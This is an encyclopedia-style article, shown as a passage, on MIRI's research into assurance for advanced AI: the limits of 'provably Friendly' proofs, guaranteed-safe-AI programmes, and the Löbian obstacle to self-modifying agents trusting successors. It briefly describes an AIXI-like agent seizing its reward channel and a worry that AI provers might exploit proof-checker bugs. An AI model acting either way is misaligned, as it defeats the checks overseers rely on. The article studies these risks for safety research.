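# Highly reliable agent design and deconfusion: MIRI's standards of assurance for AI, 2015 to 2018

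## MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the question of how much assurance is enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI systems more intelligent than people. From 2013 its researchers spent several years trying to describe mathematically how a reliable artificial reasoner would have to think, though nobody yet knew how to build one. The practical question behind this work was what someone would have to know about a very powerful AI system before being justified in running it. An answer to that question is a standard of assurance. A company may release a photo-sorting program after a week of tests, but the makers of autopilot software also want guarantees about what the program can never do.

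In its 2014 research agenda, MIRI asked for a formal understanding of why a system should work, though many people understood it to be demanding a mathematical proof that an AI would be friendly. In 2018 MIRI named its aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, funded MIRI despite publicly doubting that this research would do much for the safety of real systems.

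Both organisations wanted progress on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend, or what is good for people. These two aims can conflict, since operators may intend harm. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used the second sense, calling a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. MIRI had earlier called such a system "Friendly AI".

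### A research institute and its funder

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI's chief executive recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into it, Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

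For its first four years the institute was Yudkowsky alone, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It began to grow in 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and later the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the conference in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on January 30. Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

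MIRI also changed its work in the same months. In a strategy post that April, it cut back its outreach in favour of "Friendly AI math research" (MIRI, 2013). Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige MIRI could not match, were taking up the outreach. Mathematics also had a social advantage, because mathematicians can enjoy a crisply stated problem without sharing anyone's worries about AI. When MIRI posted one draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. MIRI sorted its open problems into philosophical ones, which nobody could yet state crisply (how to extrapolate human values, for instance), and mathematical ones, which people could start on. It hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time, as Claude Shannon had done for the idea of information, and everything it asked for later reflected that hope.

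Since 2023, MIRI has mainly sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and research is no longer its top priority. In *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds such AI this decade.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began funding AI safety in 2015 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On November 18, 2025, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

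Open Philanthropy wrote on its 2016 grant page that informal conversations with MIRI over several years had helped persuade it to make AI risk a focus area. The two organizations therefore agreed that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but they disagreed about which research would help. Open Philanthropy's funding was also important to MIRI, which spent $1.65 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy intended the larger of its two grants in this period, made in 2017, to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

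### Strength, cost and the chance of success

Arguments about standards of assurance tend to conflate how strong the evidence of safety must be, how much work it takes to get evidence that strong, and how likely the work is to succeed. All three questions came up in a conversation in October 2013, and MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, spoke for the institute. The other participants were Holden Karnofsky, later the executive director of Open Philanthropy, and Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both later served as technical advisers in the funder's review of MIRI.

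Steinhardt suspected Yudkowsky of distrusting statistical guarantees altogether. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them to cover exactly what they state. If someone makes a thousand independent draws from one barrel without a failure, the next draw has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing (1 in 1,002 by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this case). For a superintelligent system, Yudkowsky wanted something like 99.99999 per cent assurance, preferably with a few more nines. By Laplace's rule, testing alone would reach that figure after about ten million trials without a failure, and only if every trial resembled the real case. Yudkowsky thought this condition would not hold, because ten thousand runs in simulation followed by one run in the world are not draws from the same barrel, especially if the system has since become far more capable or rewritten its own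 code. He therefore doubted that testing could supply even 90 per cent assurance.

People still argue about how strong the evidence for safety must be. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, says testing is crucial for finding failures but can never establish that important classes of problems are absent. It wants developers to specify safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment.

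Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that anyone with a genuine 90 per cent guarantee for so complicated a system could probably get to 99.99999 per cent with slightly more effort. On this view, nearly all the work lies in getting any real guarantee at all. He gave no worked example. With testing, the opposite is true, because each further nine takes ten times as many trials. The claim makes sense only if the guarantee comes from understanding the system, just as someone who knows why a bridge stands can often make it much stronger with a little more steel.

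Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical research and outreach. The more technical safety research people do, he argued, the later in a system's development they can add safety. Building safety in from the beginning takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the developers to build that way. Muehlhauser compared the problem to building a Mars probe, for which engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware to guard against cosmic rays. He said a superintelligent system would need a lot more of the same care. Steinhardt did not think the comparison carried over well. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said, so the designers of a Mars rover can count on a very restricted environment.

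The chance of success is a separate question from how much assurance is needed. Nate Soares (2018), who then led MIRI, called its goal of clearing up the fundamental confusions in time "difficult, but possible". By January 2024, in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute thought it very unlikely that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent human extinction. It still wanted a far better understanding of advanced AI systems before anyone built one, but it had become much more pessimistic about getting that understanding in time.

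Funding research also requires less assurance than running an AI system. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant, it remained sceptical of MIRI's research but saw "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A small chance of a large benefit is a reasonable ground for funding research, but it does not justify switching on a system that might be catastrophic.

### Four ideas from mathematics and computer science

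A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To choose under uncertainty, an agent can average the numbers for each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and take the action with the highest average, or expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that is worth 10 if all goes well but has a one-in-ten chance of a crash worth −50. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a slow route with a certain value of 6 is the better choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Soares and Fallenstein point out that one still has to specify which possible worlds the agent considers, how probable each of them is, and how to score a model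 of the world once the agent has it.

A formal proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and proceeds by fixed rules, so a computer can check every line. Proofs appeal to engineers because they can cover cases too numerous to test. Testing a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers on every possible pair of inputs would take 2<sup>128</sup> tests, more than any computer could ever run, but a proof can cover all the pairs at once. Yudkowsky described another advantage in a 2005 comment that appears in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, a proof with ten thousand steps deserves as much trust as one with ten. Informal arguments become less reliable as they get longer. If each step independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being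 right, an argument with ten steps has about a 99 per cent chance of being right throughout, while one with ten thousand steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. This matters for an AI that rewrites itself thousands of times, because a single bad rewrite could leave nobody able to correct it.

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The predictor sees a string of bits one at a time and guesses the next. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs that print bits. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. The predictor discards any program whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1. After 01010101, for example, the program "repeat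 01 for ever" prints 0, and the program "print 01 four times, then ones for ever" prints 1. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, so the predictor strongly favours 0. If a computable process generates the string, the method's total error over all its predictions has a finite limit, which depends on the length of the shortest program for that process. No computer can carry out the method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever print another bit.

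In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended this scheme to AIXI, an agent that acts as well as predicts. In each round, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, then takes an action. It considers every program that could be its environment and that fits everything so far, weighted by simplicity as before. It calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan, takes the first step of the best one, observes the result and repeats the process. Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is uncomputable. It is also strictly separate from its environment, much as a person playing a video game is separate from the game. The player presses keys and watches the screen, but nothing in the game can touch them.

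A real AI system has no such protection, because it runs on chips inside the world it is trying to predict. AIXI cannot represent this situation exactly. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself is not computable, none of those environments contains it. It therefore has no hypothesis in which an anvil falling on a certain box would end its own thinking. A separate problem is that the reward arrives through the same channel as the observations. Soares and Fallenstein expected that an agent very good at collecting such reward would find ways to seize the channel and would neglect the things in the world that the reward was supposed to track.

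MIRI's researchers admired these constructions anyway. For the simplified case of a predictor outside the world it predicts, Solomonoff had specified exactly which worlds are possible, how to weigh them and how to score the predictor. MIRI wanted equally exact answers for an agent that is part of its world.

### Timeline, 2013 to 2018

- October 3, 2013: MIRI publishes its post on mathematical proofs. No one can build an AI that is "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, it argues, because the specification or the proof itself may contain a mistake.
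- December 23, 2014: in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute releases the agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, at first under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It later renames the agenda and adds six supporting papers and a bibliography of research up to January 2015, which it gathers on the web page MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.
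- August 2016: after a review of five of MIRI's recent results, Open Philanthropy recommends a grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. The month of the award comes from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the foundation's own grant record.
- 2017: Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, publishes a personal assessment of the research and his reasons for doubting it.
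- October 2017: Open Philanthropy awards MIRI $3.75 million over three years, the date and sum given in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A very positive review by an outside machine-learning researcher had helped to change its mind about the size of the grant.
- November 2018: Soares publishes the update that names deconfusion as the aim of MIRI's research. He also announces that the institute will no longer share its results by default.

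## What "provably Friendly" AI meant and what a proof could not cover

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" with a capital letter and described how to design a benevolent artificial mind. The phrase "provably Friendly" came into use over the following years, and many people took it to mean a mathematical guarantee that an AI would treat people well. Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct them in an October 2013 post for MIRI on mathematical proofs. He wrote that the institute's staff tried to avoid the phrase and that he could find no example of Eliezer Yudkowsky using it. A year later a reader sent him several passages that came close, and he added them to the post's notes.

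Two of the passages, both from October 2008, mention a "provably correct Friendly AI" and a Friendly AI that improves itself "provably correctly", without much explanation. A clearer post from that December describes programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence building a mind that can modify itself with "deterministic precision", making only changes that are provably correct or at least provably not catastrophic. Yudkowsky saw no other way to aim accurately enough to get a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser concluded that Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would give people more confidence in it, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world.

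Suppose an AI ranks its plans by some rule and is going to replace its planning code with something faster. It is possible in principle to prove that the new code ranks every pair of plans the same way, because both programs are exact mathematical objects. A proof that the new code will never hurt anyone would need axioms describing people, power stations and the weather, which nobody has. The proof about the ranking would establish only that the AI keeps the goal it started with, so it would hold even if the rule were a terrible one. Even this narrower kind of proof is limited by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that restricts how far a system that relies on proofs can verify the reasoning of another system like itself.

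Yudkowsky modeled his idea of provably Friendly AI on the verification of computer chips. In a 2005 comment he wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe. But people can choose lemmas, intermediate results that break the proof into manageable pieces, and a machine can then check the whole proof. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could also choose the lemmas when it rewrote itself.

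Formal proof was attractive because, unlike an informal argument, it does not become less reliable as it gets longer. An informal argument of ten thousand steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right throughout only if its author makes fewer than about one mistake per million steps. A formal proof can still fail, because the axioms may be inconsistent or the checking program may have a bug, but these risks do not grow with each new step.

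### Why a proof is not a guarantee

Muehlhauser took his main examples from cryptography, where people had been calling systems "provably secure" since Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979. In Rabin's scheme, the user publishes a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently undo this could also efficiently factor *n*. The scheme's proof of security therefore depends on the assumption that factoring large numbers is very hard, which seems to be true but which nobody has proved.

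The scheme also had a weakness that the theorem did not cover. Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could do much better by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Suppose *n* is 77, which is 7 × 11. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 23. The squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave this remainder, and the user cannot tell which number the attacker started from. If the user replies with 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, sees that 35 and 77 share the factor 7, and has the secret. The reply 32 also works, but 10 and 67 do not, so the trick succeeds about half the time, and the attacker can repeat it. It works just as well on numbers hundreds of digits long. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it applies only to attackers who cannot get the user to decrypt messages for them.

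In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures the power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while it encrypts, then uses statistics to work out the secret. Security proofs usually leave out such measurements because they treat encryption as arithmetic, not as something a physical machine does.

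Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature, called OMS, with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later another team showed that OMS was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern argues more generally that because published proofs are unreliable, there is a limit to how confident anyone should be in any conclusion, however rigorous the argument for it.

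Muehlhauser's examples show two ways a proof can fall short of a guarantee. The formal specification may leave out something people care about, or the proof itself may be invalid. Both problems apply to Friendliness, but he thought the first was much more likely there than in security or ordinary safety engineering, because specifying Friendliness takes a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy".

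A simple example shows how much the specification gap matters. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the specification is right and, independently, a 99 per cent chance that the proof is valid, and that a mistake in either is fatal. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. Cutting the chance of an invalid proof to one in a million raises this to just under 90 per cent, and no further work on the proof can raise it above 90. Even if half of all wrong specifications were harmless, the chance of success would be only about 95 per cent. Yudkowsky was asking for 99.99999 per cent that same October, which would require the chance of a fatal mistake in the specification to be below one in ten million.

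Muehlhauser still wanted proofs, arguing that they are more precise than any other method and complement testing. His slogan for MIRI's message was that an AI its makers have proved correct "might work", and one they have not proved correct "definitely won't work".

The "might" follows from everything above. The "definitely" is much harder to defend, and the post offers no argument for it. The best argument is probably that risk accumulates over repeated rewrites. If an AI rewrites itself ten thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently spoiling its goals, it is almost certain to go wrong. But this result depends heavily on those assumptions. If each version were better than the last at checking its successor, so that the risk started at 1 per cent and halved with every rewrite, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent however many rewrites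 there were. People might also catch a bad rewrite and undo it, or build an AI that does not rewrite itself at all. None of these safeguards is guaranteed, so an unproved system may well fail, but justifying "definitely" would require ruling them all out.

Muehlhauser also weakened the slogan in a footnote, where he wrote that MIRI did not expect to be able to verify an entire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or to need to. One possibility was to build only the top layer of control in a way that allowed formal proofs. Most of the system would then remain unproved, and MIRI would still have thought that it might work.

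### Karnofsky's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky had criticised the idea of a Friendliness proof more than a year earlier. In May 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument that the AI's utility function was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument and found nothing wrong. He thought that if the institute then switched the AI on, there would be a more than 90 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring.

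He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. To illustrate his worry, he quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces. Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe and then discover an error in the proof or in its formal definition of safety. Cryptographers were still making both mistakes after decades of practice, and Dai expected a Friendliness proof to be harder, without decades in which to refine it. Karnofsky thought even this understated the danger. The programmers might perfectly formalise values that turned out to be catastrophic. Or the values might be fine but the AI's model of the world faulty, and the fault might become apparent only after the AI had changed the world a great deal. These worries came from his sense that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and the institute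 seemed to be relying entirely on a theory that nobody could test first.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) denied that he had ever expected a proof to guarantee safety. A proof that the AI's self-modification was stable would mean only that the AI might work, and safety depended mostly on "proving the right thing". He agreed with Karnofsky that a team fitting the caricature, which simply trusted mathematics to keep it safe, would be dangerous. He thought Karnofsky's 90 per cent estimate of the risk was too low, because most goals that look plausible at first would kill everyone, however stable they were.

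But Yudkowsky rejected Karnofsky's figure for a team that had worked hard on choosing what to prove. He argued that people want a finite number of things and that the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. The traps are deep but finite in number, so he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss one. This is a fair challenge to a figure based on intuition, but it does little to show that the experts would succeed, since a finite problem can still be far too hard to get right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to work on it "and there was no penalty for guessing wrong", but Karnofsky's point was that the institute's plan offered no chance to correct a wrong guess.

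Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI, which works out a plan and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and leaves people to decide whether to act on it. In the comments, he described how to turn AIXI, the idealised reward-seeking agent, into a tool if somebody found a practical approximation of it. The program would print its plan and answer questions about the likely effects, and its makers would keep adjusting the program until the plans looked safe.

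Yudkowsky answered that nobody could even write down the goal. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its next input, and nobody can tell which part of such a program stands for an atom or a person. Its makers can tell it to seek certain inputs but not a certain state of the world. Yudkowsky thought the problem was unsolved even for a toy universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Small patterns called gliders crawl across this grid. Nobody knew how to specify an agent, even one with unlimited computing power, that would form its own picture of that universe and still aim to make gliders rather than the sensory signs of gliders. The specification gap therefore exists even when the goal is trivial and involves no philosophy, because someone still has to connect the symbols in the theorem to things in the world.

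### Proofs written by AI

Yudkowsky's 2005 scheme depended on an AI that could reason like a mathematician, and such AIs now exist. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge published no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. If an informal argument had 17 million steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong,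 the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 24 million.

Someone still had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement, but that was easy in this case. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of one half. Mathematicians had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the Mathlib version and found that the two statements matched. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

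A check of this kind covers only the formal theorem. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October 2026 that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. The computer's check of the Lean proof therefore did not verify the written one.

The checking programs can have faults too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that during 2026 AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. The Lean community responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there were 36 by early December. Breitner wrote one that comes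 with its own proof of correctness. A false theorem would now have to get past several programs that different people wrote in different languages. This has made the proof-error gap very small for anyone willing to write a proof in full formal detail, and AI has made such proofs far easier to produce.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use the same tools on AI systems themselves. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that it is too pessimistic to treat advanced AI as a black box. Researchers are learning to read the inner workings of neural networks, and the paper proposes turning their findings into formal descriptions that people can prove things about. David Dalrymple and colleagues called a broader version of this idea "guaranteed safe AI" in a 2024 paper. Its supporters want a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI can affect, a specification of which outcomes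 are acceptable, and a proof that the AI will meet the specification within the model. This is more ambitious than what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, because it includes the AI's behaviour in the physical world.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backed Dalrymple's version with £59 million. Dalrymple (2023) suggested in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe to use. The programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to build what ARIA describes as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. *Mathematics for Safe AI* proposed that people would eventually be able to build models that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions of human flourishing, in a form that people could audit, and the plan depended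 on this.

ARIA has since changed the plan, partly because the most advanced AI models improved faster than it had expected. Dalrymple cancelled a competition for teams to train specialised AI for the programme because, he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the same abilities soon anyway. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme also came to think that governments were less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper, and it turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without affecting any active funding.

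Formal proof has already worked in cybersecurity, so that is a sensible place to start. In an American military research programme called HACMS, engineers put formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, into real vehicles. It withstood sustained attack by testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. But the work of proving grew much too fast as systems got bigger, and AI could change that. Ammann also hopes to go beyond software with certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A simple example is the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. Friction makes the energy fall until the marble stops, so showing that the energy always falls proves that the marble will settle, without following its path. An AI might find a similar quantity for a power grid and so prove that the grid will recover from a disturbance. But the proof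 would be about the equations for the grid, and a real grid also has corroded switches and operators who make mistakes.

Critics have concentrated on this point. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that when engineers use formal models to predict how real systems will behave, they treat the results as estimates, never as guarantees. An estimate that a DNA-synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen only 1 per cent of the time is far less useful than a guarantee that it never will. The paper's LessWrong page also contains the objection that proving a program secure against attack is much easier than proving it harmless to everything else. The second proof has to specify every way in which the rest of the world could come to harm, including through a series of steps that each look innocent.

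Ammann's plan partly answers these objections. It would require limits on the probability of harm instead of guarantees that harm is impossible, and it includes monitors that compare real events with the model's predictions. Monitoring would supply some of the feedback that Karnofsky found missing in 2012, if the first sign of trouble comes early enough to act on. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. AI can help by looking for hidden assumptions and awkward cases, but a proof checker cannot verify that a specification matches what people meant.

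## Why an agent cannot simply prove that its successor is safe

An AI that improves itself by proof, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, has to prove things about a system more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a generally intelligent system that went on to create a superintelligent one, rather than specify the superintelligence directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the original system reasoned about its successors. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but verifying an AI general that runs an entire war would be a different problem, because the general could come up with strategies nobody expected.

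An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check that the successor is safe by working out what it would do in every situation. If the parent could predict all those decisions, the successor would not be any smarter, just as anyone who could predict every move of a chess champion could play as well as the champion. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had emphasised how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of minds smarter than their own. MIRI calls reasoning within this limit Vingean reflection. The parent has to trust its successor for general reasons, such as the rule the successor uses to make its choices.

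In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The approved agents approve others in turn, so the design repeats like a tile on a floor. The most straightforward way to build such an agent from formal logic did not work.

### A greenhouse that replaces its own program

Suppose a program runs a greenhouse, and its goal, G, is that the temperature never goes above 40 degrees. The program reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of the sentence "if b, then G".

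The program is now considering whether to install a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that for any action b′ the successor takes, T proves "if b′, then G". But it needs to prove that for any such action, "if b′, then G" is true.

The gap between these two statements looks tiny, and the programmers crossed it without noticing when they built the first program. They believed that T proves only true things, so they believed that the program's actions would be safe. The program can use their argument only if T contains it, which means that T has to prove, for each sentence φ of this kind:

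*If T proves φ, then φ.*

The trust statement for φ is "if T proves φ, then φ is true." Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves this statement only when T already proves φ.

So T can prove the trust statement for "if the successor opens the vents, then G" only if it can already prove that opening the vents is safe. The parent program would have to prove this for the vents, the blinds and the fans in every situation the successor might meet, which is the exhaustive check that the Vingean principle rules out. Trusting the successor's proofs was supposed to save the parent this work, but it does not. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

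### Why Löb's theorem is true

The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Using a method of Kurt Gödel's, a logician can write a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose that T proves the trust statement for φ.

1. If T proves L, then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ", because that is what L means. A computer can check proofs, so T also proves that T proves L. Together these give a proof of φ. T is strong enough to follow this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
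2. The trust statement adds "if T proves φ, then φ". So T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
3. That sentence is L, so T has just proved L.
4. T can check this proof, so T proves that T proves L. By step 2, T proves φ.

The same argument applies to every φ, so the programmers cannot solve the problem by adding trust as an axiom. If T had an axiom that everything T proves is true, it would prove that running the heaters at full power all summer keeps the greenhouse below 40 degrees, and also that 0 = 1. When φ is 0 = 1, the trust statement amounts to the claim that T never proves a contradiction, and Gödel had already shown that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

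### The same obstacle in a more flexible agent

The greenhouse program is very rigid because it does nothing without a proof that its goal will be met. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component. This component suggests an action and supplies a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. The agent can also handle uncertainty about the world, but it still cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory.

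The design closely resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares found a further problem with the Gödel machine. It must prove that a rewrite is better than staying unchanged, but if it stays unchanged, it will keep acting on proofs in a theory whose consistency it cannot establish. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the unchanged machine might accept any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

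An agent can also trust its successor too much. Imagine an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's version of itself will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Its goal will be met, so it may as well wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from showing that tomorrow's argument would be correct, so it presses the button today. Any solution to the obstacle therefore has to avoid bringing back the paradox.

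The paradox depends on the agent being completely indifferent to delay. If pressing the button today were worth even slightly more than pressing it tomorrow, the agent would press it today. But the argument uses very little formal logic, and a similar mistake could affect an agent that never writes a formal proof.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to forbid changes to the part of the system that checks proofs. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. It could accept an update if the new version is proved safe until the next update and keeps the same updating mechanism, including the proof checker. The programmers then need to convince themselves only once that the checker is sound. The theorem prover Milawa is a little more flexible. It lets users replace its entire checker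 if they prove that the new one accepts only statements that the old one could also have proved. Neither method runs into Löb's theorem, because neither requires the system to prove that its own theorems are true. However, no later version can ever use a stronger theory.

Another way is for each generation to use a weaker theory than its parent. Let T<sub>0</sub> be the standard axioms of set theory. T<sub>1</sub> is T<sub>0</sub> plus the axiom that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, T<sub>2</sub> adds the same axiom about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A greenhouse program that uses T<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>6</sub>, because T<sub>7</sub> includes the axiom that whatever T<sub>6</sub> proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T<sub>5</sub>. After seven replacements the program is using T<sub>0</sub>, and it cannot approve another successor in this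 way. If it had started with T<sub>1,000,000</sub> and replaced itself once a second, it would have reached T<sub>0</sub> in less than twelve days.

A technical adviser to Open Philanthropy thought a chain of theories was an easy way out, since it can have any finite length. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that it helped "in a sense". But he said that MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of something missing from the theory of reasoning, not planning to run agents of this kind. The adviser's suggestion is hard to fault as engineering, since a chain of 10<sup>30</sup> theories would allow one replacement a second for about two trillion times the age of the universe. It is still a strange picture of self-improvement, because every generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before.

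Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one can trust the next. The trust covers only claims that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check each moment separately. This includes "The greenhouse never goes above 40 degrees" if the program's world is computable, but excludes "Somebody eventually presses the button", the goal that causes the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the method to agents that maximise expected utility, but still regarded it as a partial solution.

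### Model polymorphism and the HOL project

Model polymorphism, a version of an idea that MIRI also called parametric polymorphism, keeps the descending chain but leaves its length unspecified. In the operating-system example, the updating mechanism accepts a new version only with a proof that, for every number *t*, if *t* levels of trust are available, then the new version and all the versions it permits will behave safely through *t* updates.

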